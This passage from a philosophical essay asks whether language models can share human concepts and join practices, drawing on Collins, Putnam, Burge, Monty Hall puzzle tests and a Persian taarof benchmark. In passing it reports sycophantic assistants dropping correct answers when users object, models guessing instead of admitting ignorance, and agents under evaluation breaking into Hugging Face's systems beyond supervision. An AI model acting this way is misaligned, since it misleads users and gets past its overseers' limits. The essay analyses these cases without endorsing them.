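The researchers measured the judges' success with a statistic called d′ ("d prime"), which is 0 if the judges cannot tell genuine descriptions from pretended ones and rises as they get better at it. The percentages in brackets in the table show how often such a judge would be right if she saw one genuine and one pretended description side by side, as in Collins's games. They are calculated by dividing d′ by the square root of 2 and looking up the result in the cumulative normal distribution.

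| Judges | Sighted people posing as blind | Blind people posing as sighted |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 0.94 (75%) | 0.24 (57%) |
| Specialists | 0.68 (68%) | 0.40 (61%) |
| Other sighted | 0.44 (62%) | 0.67 (68%) |

Arsal and colleagues correctly predicted that blind judges would be better than ordinary sighted judges at spotting people who pretended to be blind. They also predicted that blind people would pass as sighted, but sighted judges detected them well above chance, and only the blind judges did no better than guessing.

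Arsal and colleagues suggest that Dreyfus may have been right, and that people who have never crossed a street by sight cannot fully describe doing so. But the blind participants may have had little talk to learn from, because sighted people discuss tennis and traffic jams but rarely describe how they look at a junction before stepping off the kerb. If so, the result is compatible with Collins's view, since he requires immersion in the relevant conversation.

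Judges in the modified game also could not ask questions, which are part of what makes the original informative. This may be why the blind judges did worse than in Collins's game. Length may also have given away some sighted people posing as blind, whose descriptions averaged 184 words, compared with 338 for blind people's genuine ones. Blind people posing as sighted gave descriptions about as long as the real ones, so length was not a clue there.

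The specialists, who had worked with blind people for 13 years on average, were somewhat better than other sighted judges at detecting sighted pretenders, but the difference could be due to chance. The study did not test how well the specialists could pretend to be blind, which would be a more direct test of what they had learned.

### Three kinds of body

In 2020 Collins revised his view of what Madeleine's case implies for computers. He had argued that a lion cub could learn human language if people brought it up. He now pointed out that people raise cats and dogs at home, often much like children, and that none has become fluent. Chimpanzees raised among people have learned only a little. The animals get plenty of conversation, so he concluded that they must lack the right kind of brain.

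He therefore distinguished three meanings of "body". The individual body is one person's body, with its particular abilities and limits. The species body is the form typical of a species. Human brains evolved together with upright walking, hands and speech, so someone whose body is very unusual still inherits a brain that the species body made possible. A generalised body has the senses that people share with many animals, such as a sense of up and down, movement and the pull of gravity.

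Collins still thinks the individual body doesn't matter much. Madeleine could not do most of what people around her did, but she had a human brain and a generalised body. A computer starts with neither, unless engineers give it sensors and moving parts, and even then some would deny that sensors amount to senses. Collins withdrew his unqualified support for Lenat's argument because, if Madeleine's case proved that any computer could learn a language, it would also prove that a dog could.

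He did not conclude that computers can never learn human concepts. He thought a machine that worked like a human brain could join any human society through conversation alone. He left open whether it would also need a generalised body, but said that those who think so have yet to show it or say how much of a body would be enough.

The comparison with pets shows that conversation teaches only a learner able to learn from it, but not that this ability requires a brain like ours. Computers differ from people in other ways than dogs do, and a machine that became fluent by some other method would be a counterexample to any rule drawn from dogs. Collins has gone on to study language models, and his test for understanding, the imitation game, depends on what the players can say, not on what their brains are like.

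He also admits that talk has limits even for people. He doubts that it lets anyone imagine giving birth or being tortured, although he thinks someone fluent enough could answer questions about these experiences. People also rarely discuss some subjects. For example, soldiers are often reluctant to describe the front line to people who were not there, so a young man may hear only patriotic speeches and have no good conversation to learn from.

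### Elms and arthritis

Interactional expertise takes years to acquire, but people use many words correctly with far less effort. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975) that he could not tell an elm from a beech. Everything he knew about elms, such as that they are large trees that lose their leaves in autumn, was also true of beeches. But when he said "elm" he was still talking about elms and not beeches, because other people in his community could tell the two apart and he used the word as they did. He called this reliance on other people's knowledge the division of linguistic labour.

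Tyler Burge, another American philosopher, extended the idea from words to thoughts in "Individualism and the Mental" (1979). He imagined a man who has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it. The man tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that arthritis affects only joints, and the man accepts this and asks what else might be wrong with his leg. If he had been using "arthritis" in a private sense that included thighs, he would have had no reason to accept the correction. Burge concludes that the man was thinking about arthritis all along but had a false belief about it.

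Burge then imagines the same man in a community where doctors apply the word "arthritis" to pains in the thigh as well. His body, sensations and history are the same, but what he tells the doctor is now true. According to Burge, he also has a different thought, because the word means something different in his community. What a person is thinking about can therefore depend on how other people use words.

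Philosophers call this reliance on other people's use of a word "deference". It lets Putnam refer to elms without teaching him anything about them. He understands elms much less well than Collins understands gravitational waves. A botanist would expose Putnam as a non-expert with one question, whereas nine physicists failed to expose Collins.

Relying on other people's authority for a concept also requires some minimum knowledge of what the word means. Burge says that if someone thought "orangutan" was the name of a fruit drink, we would not conclude that he believed he had been drinking apes for breakfast. Putnam notes that the minimum varies from word to word. English speakers expect each other to know that tigers have stripes, but not to recognise an elm.

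### Chatbots and deference

In "Sharing Our Concepts with Machines" (2021), Patrick Butlin used this idea to argue that some machines could share human concepts. He considered chatbots and language models such as GPT-3, none of which perceived anything except text. In his view, a language model by itself cannot understand what people say about trees, because it performs only linguistic tasks and so does not represent trees. He thought a chatbot was a better candidate because it may have a task that concerns the world outside language.

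Suppose a chatbot arranges visits from tree surgeons. A woman writes that the elm by her gate is dying, and the chatbot finds someone who treats elms. It succeeds only if the right tree gets the right treatment. It has never seen an elm and could not recognise one, but Putnam could not recognise one either. Butlin argues that a chatbot can possess the concepts it needs without any perceptual contact with the world, because people share concepts through language, as Burge described.

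Putnam himself was more sceptical about machines. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), he thought that a machine that could converse about apples but could not sense or act would not be referring to apples, since it would go on talking the same way if apples ceased to exist. Butlin's requirement that the chatbot have a task outside language partly answers this objection. If all the elms died, the tree surgeons would report that they had none to treat, and the chatbot would have to change its bookings.

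It is also unclear whether a chatbot really defers to experts. Burge's patient gives up his belief about arthritis because he recognises that the doctor knows better. He would not give it up if a stranger on a bus told him that arthritis was a kind of mushroom. A chatbot that accepted both corrections would be following whoever spoke last, as the dog with the sugar follows its owner. To defer as the patient does, it would have to know whom to trust about which words. This is partly knowledge about people. A chatbot might learn it from text, and researchers could test whether it had.

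Butlin's argument supports only the community version of the participation claim. If everyone who used the word "elm" relied on someone else to recognise elms, nobody could settle what the word applied to. Collins and Evans similarly suggest that a practice's language would wither or become distorted if its speakers lost contact with the people who carry out the practice.

### Whether one can defer about shame

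Deference works for "ashamed" in at least one respect. When the woman who has never felt shame says that her brother is ashamed of his accent, she is talking about what he feels, not something she has imagined. If he told her that he was only annoyed, she would take it back. A chatbot that used the word in the same way, and accepted the right corrections, would have as good a claim to be talking about shame as about elms.

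Experts on shame are harder to identify. Psychologists can explain how shame differs from guilt, but they test their theories against the reports of people who have felt both. The brother is usually a better authority on his own shame than any psychologist, though people can mistake one feeling for another. So anyone who defers to others about shame must defer to a great many ordinary people, who will not always agree.

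The minimum for "ashamed" is also higher than for "elm" and closer to that for "tiger". People would not say that someone knew the word if she could not tell shame from fear. They have a practical reason for expecting more. Putnam could wait for a botanist before cutting down a tree, but when a dinner guest starts to imitate the brother's accent, his sister has only a few seconds to change the subject. She has to know already whether he will be ashamed, and she could have learned this from years of living and talking with him.

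Deferring to other people about shame is a poor substitute for talking with them about it, and such conversations may be harder to find than conversations about tennis. People tend to hide what they are ashamed of, as soldiers keep quiet about the front. But they do write about it in novels, memoirs and anonymous messages, so a reader, or a machine that learns from text, may find confessions that the brother's friends have never heard.

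Deferring to others works less well for "shameful" than for "ashamed". If a botanist tells a man that the tree by his gate is an elm, he can tell his neighbour the same and mean exactly what the botanist meant. But if his sister tells him that it was shameful to leave the party early, and he cannot see anything wrong with it, he cannot explain to his neighbour what was wrong with leaving. Like Williams's outsider with the pupils' slang, he can only report that she finds it shameful.

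A chatbot that learned from many people what they find shameful could accurately report their verdicts and their reasons. If a user asked whether she had behaved shamefully, it could tell her what most people would think and why. She might still want to know whether the chatbot agreed with them. A botanist's word would settle whether a tree is an elm, but no number of other people's verdicts would settle whether she had behaved shamefully.

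## What language models acquire from text, and how they do on tests

A language model that can report what most people find shameful has learned this from what people wrote. But a language model will have trouble learning the parts of a practice that people never write down.

### What people write down

Writing shows how people use the word "promise", in the many sentences where someone makes a promise, breaks one or complains about one. It also includes reasons, such as an advice columnist's explanation of why a promise to a dying aunt still counts after her funeral. Some writing corrects people's mistakes about promises. In 1892 an English court explained at length why a company had made a real promise, and not just a boast, when it advertised £100 for anyone who caught influenza after using its "smoke ball". A model trained on this judgment gets something like the correction Winch thought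 a learner needs, although the judges were correcting the company rather than the model.

Other parts of the practice seldom get into writing. A family may mention only in conversation that an uncle's promises are unreliable. Everyone in an office may know that the manager's "by Friday" means Monday, and have no reason to mention it. And if pupils at a school started treating a thumbs-up as a promise to come last month, a model that finished training last year will lack that information unless someone supplies it.

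Language models should do well on questions about stable practices that people write about a lot, and worse on questions about practices that people rarely describe or that have recently changed. A person who knew these practices only from reading should show the same pattern, so finding it in models would not show that they differ from human readers.

### A paper that physicists ignored

In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026), Harry Collins and the computer scientist Simon Thorne apply Collins's views about conversation to language models. They argue that scientific knowledge begins in conversation among small groups of experts and reaches print only later. They return to the laser that nobody could build from published instructions. People who worked from circuit diagrams naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made one of its leads too long for the laser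 to work. People who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the electrode. They could succeed without knowing why the position mattered, which became widely known only later.

Collins also once sent some gravitational-wave physicists a paper attacking the standard design of their detectors. Its author was a physics professor, and one of the physicists remarked that he "knows how to write a scientific paper". They still chose not to study it further. They had never heard of him or the journal, he had achieved little in science, and the journal's contributors mostly cited each other. Something about the style also seemed wrong, and the paper looked like a typical attack on relativity, which physicists had stopped taking seriously. Collins added that their training had taught them where to direct their attention.

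Collins and Thorne think such judgements are almost entirely unstated, and that physicists learn them by talking with colleagues. But an obscure journal, a thin record and a closed circle of citations can all be seen in print, and Collins and Thorne accept that a model might learn similar criteria from text. They object that a model relying on what is common in print would also dismiss every radical new idea, whereas physicists considered a wild claim by Joe Weber about his detectors because they respected him. But Weber's reputation is also documented in print. A better test would be whether a model can distinguish obscure papers that physicists ignored from obscure papers they took seriously, when nothing has been published about either decision.

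### Goats after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne have more direct evidence from the Monty Hall puzzle. On a game show, one of three boxes, A, B and C, contains a car, and the other two contain goats. A contestant picks A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens C to show her a goat and offers to let her switch to B. She should accept. Her first choice had a one in three chance of being right, and the host can show her a goat whether it was right or not, so that chance stays the same. The car is therefore in B two times out of three.

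In a 2023 blog post, Colin Fraser described giving ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass. ChatGPT still recommended switching doors because of the odds, although the contestant could see where the prize was. Later versions answered correctly. Collins and Thorne think this was because people had discussed Fraser's puzzle online or developers had corrected the model by hand, not because its reasoning had improved.

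They therefore invented a new version, in which survivors of an apocalypse play the game. In late April 2025 they gave it to 20 models, and all 20 recommended switching to improve the chance of winning the car. They also gave it to people, after explaining the original puzzle and its solution. Ten people gave usable answers, and all ten considered that a survivor might prefer the goat, which gives milk and meat, to a car with no petrol. A contestant who wants a goat should stay with A, which has a two-in-three chance of containing one. One person wanted to switch to C, where the goat was already visible.

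The comparison was slightly uneven. Collins and Thorne received 14 human replies and discarded four, two because they gave no reasons and two because they disputed the standard solution. Someone who replied only "yes" may never have thought about the goat. The people had also just heard the standard solution, so they could guess that the researchers now wanted a different answer, while the models got no such hint. The models' answer is also defensible, since the survivors had agreed to play a game in which the car is the prize. These problems make the result less clear but probably don't explain a difference as large as ten out of fourteen against none out of twenty. The models date from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about their successors.

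Too much writing on a subject can also cause mistakes. In Schrödinger's thought experiment, a cat in a closed box has an even chance of being alive. Nikhil Anand asked OpenAI's GPT-4o about a cat that was already dead when someone put it in the box, and the model still gave it a 50% chance. Collins and Thorne call this overshadowing, because the familiar version of a problem outweighs the detail that makes the new one different. Many people make a similar mistake when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. They answer "two", though the ark was Noah's. So even on subjects that have been written about a lot, models may do badly on an unusual case that closely resembles a famous one.

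### Whether the explanation can still fail

Collins and Thorne expect models to handle the apocalypse puzzle differently within a year or so of publication, because people will have written about it by then. This makes their explanation hard to refute, since they can attribute either failure or success to whether people have discussed the puzzle.

One of Collins and Thorne's own results doesn't fit the explanation well. Collins tried a version in which the doors were solid but the goats had defecated on the way into their boxes. ChatGPT answered perfectly, and they admit that how it did so "remains a puzzle". Perhaps the model had learned from discussions of the glass doors that a clue to the car's location matters more than the odds. If so, it applied that lesson to a case that, as far as anyone knows, nobody had written about.

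They claim that some apparent improvements in models come mainly from changes in what people have written, though they do not deny that better designs and training methods also help. This is very likely true of some puzzles. Their bolder claim is that models fail as soon as someone asks a new kind of question. Researchers could test this by keeping some questions secret.

Suppose researchers write 40 new puzzles, publish 20 and keep the rest secret. Today's model solves five in each set. Two years later, a new model solves 18 of the published puzzles. If it still solves only five of the secret ones, Collins and Thorne are right that the improvement came from online discussion of the puzzles. If it solves 17, such discussion cannot be the reason. A defender of their view could reply that the secret puzzles resembled something already in print, so both sides should agree beforehand on which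 puzzles count as new. The researchers would also have to stop developers from collecting the secret puzzles during the first test.

### Thirteen kinds of failure

In June 2026 Collins, Thorne, Robert Evans and Paul Newbury published a longer list of 13 kinds of failure, all of which they trace to where models get their information. Three concern reflexivity (a system's ability to assess what it knows), four concern how models interact with people, and six are simple technical mistakes.

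Cardiff Metropolitan University's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026) summarises the argument that children acquire a "classroom sensibility", which includes knowing when evidence is sufficient and when to admit uncertainty. On this argument, models instead have a "response imperative", a tendency to answer even without a reliable basis. This fits McCarty and Morales's finding that people sometimes said they could not solve a picture puzzle and models never did.

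However, the response imperative may have a simpler explanation. Suppose developers give a model one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one in four chance of being right then earns 0.25 points on average, so the model always does better by guessing. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess earns 0.25 − 0.75, or −0.5, and the model does better to admit that it doesn't know. If changing the scoring fixed the problem, the model would not have needed a classroom to learn to admit ignorance. Collins holds that human intelligence belongs to societies and not to individuals, which may explain some of the failures on the list, but sorting failures into kinds does not show what caused them.

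### Refusing politely in Persian

Taarof is a Persian custom of ritual politeness in which people decline what they want and offer what they may not want to give. For example, an Iranian taxi driver may tell his passenger at the end of a ride, "Be my guest this time," but the passenger is still expected to pay. Iranians learn taarof mostly without formal instruction, through years of living with others who practise it, so it is a good test of what a model can learn without taking part.

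*We Politely Insist* (Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 450 role-play scenarios based on academic and cultural descriptions of taarof. Five native speakers reviewed the scenarios. Taarof was appropriate in about 70% of them and out of place in the rest. For example, an employee whose boss offers her coffee should decline at first, but a chief executive whose employee has brought a traditional tea for everyone should accept it, since declining could seem disrespectful. A model that had only learned to refuse offers would get the second case wrong.

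GPT-4 graded whether each reply met a written expectation, and its grades matched a human check on 47 of 50 replies. The researchers also tested 11 native speakers, 11 heritage speakers (who typically grow up with the language in another country) and 11 people who were not Iranian.

| | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
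| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models, all from 2024, were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 further trained on Persian text. They did about as well as people with no background in the Iranian custom of taarof, and their replies were not rude. A program that measures politeness rated 84% of Llama 3's replies as at least somewhat polite, but only 42% of Llama 3's replies were right in situations where Iranians would expect taarof.

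*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026), a paper on how to test models' knowledge of cultures, suggests that the models did badly because they had trained mostly on text in other languages. The results partly support this. All five models did best on gifts, probably because they had seen more about refusing a gift at first, which Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette also expect. But Dorna, which had trained on extra Persian text, scored slightly below Llama 3, so the extra text did not help. People who share a custom rarely explain it to each other, so more of their ordinary writing may add little.

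The models had also learned more than their English scores reflected. When the researchers translated the scenarios into Persian, DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, and GPT-4o's rose by 33 points. Mentioning Iran in the English version made little difference to these two models, so it was apparently the language that led them to apply the custom. A low score can therefore mean that a model has learned something but does not use it.

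Sadr and colleagues then tried to teach Llama 3 the custom. Putting 12 examples in the prompt raised its score where taarof was appropriate from 37% to 58%. They got a larger gain with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of good and bad replies to make the good ones relatively more likely. On 78 such scenarios kept out of training, the model's right answers rose from 29 to 62, or 79.5%, close to the native speakers' score. It also improved slightly where taarof was out of place, from 17 to 19 out of 27, so it had not simply learned to refuse everything.

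This is evidence against a strict learning claim, because the model acquired in training much of what people need years of living among Iranians to learn. The evidence is limited because the test scenarios covered the same kinds of taarof as the training ones, and each required only one reply. A real exchange may take several rounds of offer and refusal, and the hard part is often knowing when to stop. A defender of the claim can add that the researchers chose the good and bad replies to fit Iranian norms, so the model was corrected by the standards of people who practise taarof. That is true, but a person who learned only from such corrections would not have taken part in the custom either.

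### Whether getting it right is enough

Even if a later model did as well as native speakers at every stage of such an exchange, philosophers would still disagree about whether it understood taarof.

On one view, understanding a language is a skill, and performance can show that someone has it. *A Loosely Wittgensteinian Conception of the Linguistic Understanding of Artificial Neural Networks* develops this view from Taylor's later idea of intrinsic rightness. An ape that presses a button marked "banana" and gets a banana has succeeded, and we can explain its success without mentioning language. But someone describing a banana succeeds only if her words are the right ones for it. Taarof, the Persian system of politeness, is like the second case. When an employee declines her boss's offer of coffee, she isn't trying to get coffee or avoid it, and her words are right because they suit their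 relationship.

On the skill view, a system understands a language if it performs tasks in that language about as well as people do and can adapt to new texts and tasks with a little practice. The requirement to adapt rules out memorization. For example, a program that translated Chinese into English perfectly but could not learn to answer simple questions about a Chinese text would not understand Chinese.

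A high score alone does not satisfy these conditions. By December 2022, models based on Google's language model BERT had scored 91.3 on a set of language tests on which people scored 87.1. The author still did not credit them with understanding, because models of this type made mistakes that no competent speaker would make. For example, BERT completed "A robin is not a ..." with almost the same words as "A robin is a ...". The author expected later models to overcome such problems and thought they might then understand language.

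A writer in Scientific American argues that models often match people's answers for reasons quite unlike human reasoning: "Where a human judges, a model correlates." In the taarof study, when a woman offered to pay for dinner, GPT-4o correctly insisted on paying but gave the wrong reason, that the man customarily pays. The custom in this case is the same for men and women. Some non-Iranian participants gave the same explanation, however, so the mistake is not unique to machines. It would also show up in the answers if the researchers changed the scenario to two women.

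Different reasons usually lead to different answers in some cases, and a defender of the skill view can count those answers as evidence. If a model gave right answers and good explanations in every case anyone could devise, the objection would no longer be about the evidence. It would be closer to the constitution claim, and would need a separate argument for why it matters how the model produces its answers.

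Wallis (2026), in *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language*, argues that models "do" language without understanding it. He uses Wittgenstein's example of a child who brings a builder the right stone when he shouts "slab" or "block". If the builder always asks for three blocks and then a pyramid, the child may fetch the pyramid before he asks. The builder thinks the child knows he is building a tower, but she may only have learned what comes next. Wallis thinks models have picked up human practices from text in the same way, and so can be fluent and still recommend putting glue on pizza.

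The comparison shows how someone could join in a practice successfully without knowing its point. But the child has learned a sequence of her own actions, while a model has learned sequences of words, most of them about people's actions. Those words also include the builder's reasons, so a model trained on text about why people build towers may be able to produce an explanation of what the pyramid is for, which the child cannot.

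### Whether "understanding" changes when people apply it to machines

In *On Travelling Concepts*, Stokhof (2025) doubts that there is a yes or no answer to whether models understand. Like proponents of the skill view, he treats understanding as an ability to do something in the right way. He adds that people judge understanding by degree and relative to a comparison group. For example, a pupil may understand calculus well for a high-school student but badly for an engineer. Stokhof calls understanding a "travelling concept" because its criteria change with the people and purposes involved, and he expects them to change again as machines become part of everyday life.

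On this account, we don't have to give a single verdict on the taarof scores. Llama 3 began with about as much understanding of the custom as a non-Iranian, and after training it came close to a native speaker, at least for first replies. That might be enough to write a phrasebook, but not to mediate between two families arranging a wedding.

Stokhof also thinks understanding is tied to other abilities, such as caring and deliberating. For example, his watch reminds him to stand every hour even when he is ill and should stay in bed, because it cannot work out when the reminder is inappropriate. Equal ability also does not make something a participant in a practice, just as cheetahs do not compete in sprint races even though they are faster than any sprinter. He thinks people will count a machine as taking part in a practice only if the practice is close to their everyday concerns and the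 machine can surprise them in ways that make sense to them, for example by raising a new but related topic in conversation. A calculator cannot do this because it follows fixed rules, and a lottery machine cannot because its surprises are random.

One risk of his proposal is that if people get used to saying that machines understand, the statement could become true because the word's meaning has changed, even if the machines haven't improved. Stokhof replies that such changes are not arbitrary, since a concept has to remain useful in practice. One reason to say that someone understands taarof is to tell others which tasks they can leave to her. A useful test would therefore specify which tasks a model can do, how well it does them, and whom it is being compared with.

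### A fair test

The taarof benchmark provides most of what such a test needs, but its scoring is too rigid. GPT-4 compared each reply with a written expectation, and in scenarios where taarof was expected, it marked even native speakers' replies wrong 18% of the time. Some of those replies were surely mistakes, but others may have been good replies that the researchers had not thought of. Iranians who did not write the scenarios should judge whether each reply is appropriate, without knowing whether a person or a machine produced it. They should also be able to continue the conversation and ask for reasons.

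The cases should be new. Iranians could describe awkward moments from their recent lives that nobody has written about, and the researchers could keep these descriptions off the internet. The set should include pairs of cases that differ in one detail, such as who is offering the tea, and cases where the usual rule gives the wrong answer. To test the prediction about change, the researchers could add customs that have shifted since the model's training ended and see whether it does worse on those. They would have to turn off the model's web access so that it couldn't look up the answers.

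The non-Iranians in the study knew little about taarof, so matching them is no great achievement for a model. Native speakers differ from a model in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one. The most important addition would therefore be two groups of informed outsiders, one of people who have read a lot about taarof but never practised it, and one of people who have also spent months discussing it with Iranians. Collins would expect the second group to do better.

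The test would also have to be fairly large. If one group gave acceptable replies in 70% of cases and another in 80%, 60 independent replies from each would leave a margin of error of about 16 points on the difference, too wide to detect it. About 150 from each would reduce the margin to 10 points. Researchers could also use Collins's imitation games, but a model might fail those for its odd style rather than for misjudging an offer.

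If a model did as well as native speakers, including when the judges questioned it, that would be strong evidence that taarof can be learned without taking part in it. If it did only as well as people who had read about the custom, it would probably be limited by what people have written down. If it did worse than those readers, they were probably drawing on something besides the text, perhaps their own experience of offering a guest food while hoping he would refuse.

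## Whether machines can become participants

A model that passed every test of taarof could identify when a guest should refuse a second glass of tea, even though it has never been a guest. Software now books rooms and answers letters for people, and engineers are building robots to work in homes. Whether any of these machines could take part in human practices depends on what taking part involves.

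A woman who joins a choir can meet five conditions of participation. Others correct her, as when the other altos tell her that she came in a bar early. She also corrects them. A few months after joining, she tells the conductor that he has left out a repeat, and he checks the score. She answers for what she says, so when she forgets the keys she had promised to bring, people ask her what happened and she apologises. She has something at stake, and sleeps badly before the concert because she wants it to go well. Finally, the other members accept her. They save her a seat, and would ring her if she stopped coming.

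People can meet some of these conditions without meeting the rest. A newspaper critic corrects the choir but doesn't belong to it, and the conductor's baby, whom everyone adores, can't be held responsible for anything. Suppose the choir uses a chatbot that answers questions about the music, a software agent that books halls and writes letters by itself, and a robot that sets out chairs and talks to people as they arrive. The chatbot and the agent are fairly ordinary in 2026, but the robot is imaginary.

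### Correcting and being corrected

An alto asks a chatbot how to sing the Latin word "pacem". It recommends a hard "c", and she replies that most choirs sing it the Italian way, like the "ch" in "cheese". The chatbot then gets the word right for the rest of the conversation. *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024) describes versions of ChatGPT that remembered nothing once a conversation had ended, so the next singer to ask would have got the same wrong answer. Some chatbots now keep notes about their users. Developers can also train a model on people's corrections, as Sadr and colleagues did with taarof, which changes its answers to everyone.

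The agent works on tasks over time and can keep files. If the treasurer tells it never to book the hall with the broken heating again, it can record this and act on it all winter. The robot could do the same with corrections about the chairs. All three machines can therefore take correction, at least in the sense that people's objections change what they do.

Chatbots also correct people's spelling and arithmetic every day, but it is less clear that they apply a standard in doing so. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that AI assistants often gave up correct answers when a user objected, and that people had probably encouraged this by rating agreement highly. To correct others as the pupil corrected her teacher about "probably", the chatbot would have to stand by what it said about "pacem" when it was right and change it when it was wrong. Researchers can test whether a chatbot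 does this, and nothing about how models work seems to rule it out.

Collins worries that people will accept machines' corrections too readily. If half the singers in a country ask the same chatbot about "pacem", its answer may become the accepted one, whatever choirs did before. The chatbot would then greatly influence a practice it does not belong to. Collins fears that people will adopt the machines' values, or those of the companies that control them, and will not notice because the machines write so well.

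### Answering for what one says

Suppose the agent writes to the owner of a hall, "We will confirm by Friday," and then does nothing. The owner, who has turned another choir away, will complain to the treasurer. A tribunal in British Columbia decided a similar case in 2024. A chatbot on Air Canada's website had wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to compensate him.

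Fenoglio thinks this is how responsibility always works with language models. When someone acts on a model's output, the consequences fall on the people who endorsed and deployed it, however capable the model is. He applies this to an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents took a route nobody had foreseen and moved faster than people could supervise them. Fenoglio calls this "unsupervised execution, not autonomy", because people had set the objective and the permissions, and people detected, contained and answered for the breach.

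He is right about who answered for the attack, but that reflects present institutions, and he leaves open whether future ones could give a machine a different position. Company law is a partial precedent. A company can make contracts, be sued and pay compensation from its own funds, although it has no body or feelings. A legislature could similarly let the choir's agent hold a fund to compensate people it had let down, and could withdraw its licence if it broke its word too often. However, a company acts through directors and employees, who can lose their jobs or feel ashamed. The agent might have no such people behind it, so the hall's owner would get his money but no meaningful apology.

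Fenoglio also says that standing in a practice is something others confer, not a capacity that a system has or lacks. This is true in the same way that skill with figures does not make someone a choir's treasurer until the members elect her. But the members want a treasurer who remembers what she agreed to and can explain the accounts. Fenoglio says that greater capability makes people more likely to attribute standing to a machine by mistake. Greater capability might also, at some point, give them a good reason to confer it.

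### Having something at stake

The American philosopher John Haugeland thought that machines failed to understand language because, in his words, "computers don't give a damn". In "Understanding Natural Language" (1979), he tells a story about a friend whose pet rat was frightened by a dog and ran so far up the leg of her jeans that any movement might have crushed it. She had to take her jeans down in public to get it out, and passers-by applauded. Haugeland thought that to follow such a story, a listener needs some sense of what it would be like to be that woman, at risk of both embarrassing herself and crushing her pet.

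A current language model can explain why the story is funny, so explaining it doesn't require caring. But caring also directs people's attention to things nobody has mentioned. If the treasurer asks for the cheapest hall, the agent may find one up two flights of stairs, even though one of the tenors uses a wheelchair. A member who cared about the choir would probably have thought of him. Developers could train the agent to check for such needs, and it might then do as well as a caring member most of the time. But it would depend on someone having foreseen the kind of thing that matters.

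Haugeland's claim is doubtful if it means that understanding requires caring at every moment. A severely depressed man may not care whether anyone keeps a promise to him, yet he still knows what a promise is. He cared once, though, and may have learned about promises because he did, so the example does not show that someone could learn the concept without ever caring.

Agents can pursue an outcome persistently. In the Hugging Face attack, as Fenoglio describes it, they exploited one security weakness after another to reach a test's narrow goal. This persistence doesn't establish that they cared about the result, though it looks that way from outside. A chess program also pursues a win, but few people think it is worse off when it loses, whereas the alto is worse off after a bad concert because she will lie awake thinking about it.

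The robot seems closer to having something at stake, since its battery runs down and a fall can break its arm. Engineers could make it protect itself, but they could also fit a new arm or load its memory into another body, and it is unclear what the robot would then have lost. A legislature could give an agent money but could not make it mind losing that money. A machine could have something at stake in the alto's sense only if its life could go well or badly for it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that the AI developer Anthropic entertains the idea that its model Claude might have "some kind of consciousness or moral status".

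### The friend with wires in his head

In *Artificial Forms of Life*, Sunday Grève (2023) argues that a machine could share the human form of life completely, and would then be conscious and intelligent in the same way people are. He is replying to philosophers such as Thomas Fuchs, who holds that robots cannot share our form of life because they are not alive. Sunday Grève takes Wittgenstein's "form of life" to mean a pattern of activity, considered together with its history and surroundings. Living things provide the pattern, but he sees no reason why a nonliving thing could not share it.

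He asks readers to imagine that society has always contained about as many humanoid robots as human beings. The robots have near-perfect imitations of human digestion, circulation and reproduction, and mix with human beings at every level of society. For thousands of years nobody looks inside a head, so nobody notices the difference. Words such as "human", "intelligent" and "in pain" have always applied to both groups. When someone discovers that half the population has no brain, neither group has a good reason to conclude that the other never felt anything.

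People called each other angry or clever long before they knew what brains did, so Sunday Grève thinks our own psychological concepts developed in essentially the same way as those in the story. If a robot lived exactly as we do, finding that it had no brain would therefore not be enough to show that it had no mind.

John Searle disagreed. He thought anyone who opened the robot's head and found something very different from a brain would rightly conclude that it was only "an ingenious mechanical dummy". Sunday Grève attributes this reaction to bias in favour of our own kind. He asks what you would think if your best friend's head popped open at dinner, revealing wires, and your friend calmly began to explain. He doubts you would decide that your friend had never been conscious.

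Most people would probably hesitate to decide that. But the example is persuasive in large part because of the years of friendship, in which the friend has taken and given advice, kept promises and been hurt, so he appears to have met all five conditions already. The argument gives a good reason not to stop counting someone as a participant because of what he is made of, but it does not explain how a machine could become one. Sunday Grève also admits that the argument concerns our concept of a mind more directly than minds themselves, which is why he says only that machines can "probably" meet whatever conditions there are.

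The argument gives little support to the idea that existing machines qualify as participants in human life. The robot would need to sweat, sleep, get drunk and go through puberty, and to have human limits on its memory and speed of thought, so a robot with superhuman abilities would not qualify. Sunday Grève grants that such a robot may seem improbable, and that we may seem much more likely to build machines, such as care robots, with forms of life close to ours but clearly different. But he expects human and humanoid forms of life to converge in the long run, because people keep demanding new technology and may also use it to enhance themselves.

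He applies the same standard to animals. Wittgenstein asked whether someone could teach a dog to simulate pain, and answered that it might learn to howl on certain occasions when nothing hurt, but that "the right surroundings" for real simulation would be missing. Sunday Grève concludes that dog fear and human fear each get their nature from a whole way of living, so dog fear is not an imperfect version of human fear. An apology from the choir's chatbot also lacks its usual surroundings. When the alto apologised about the keys, she had let people down, and she took care the next week. If the chatbot apologises and the conversation then ends, its apology shares little with hers beyond the words.

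Understanding a concept may not require sharing the whole of human life. The choir's robot would never go through puberty, but if it said it would bring the keys next week, people relied on it, and it made sure to bring them, it would share much of the practice of promising. Some concepts may require more of a human life than others. "Promise" seems to require less than "widow" or "homesick".

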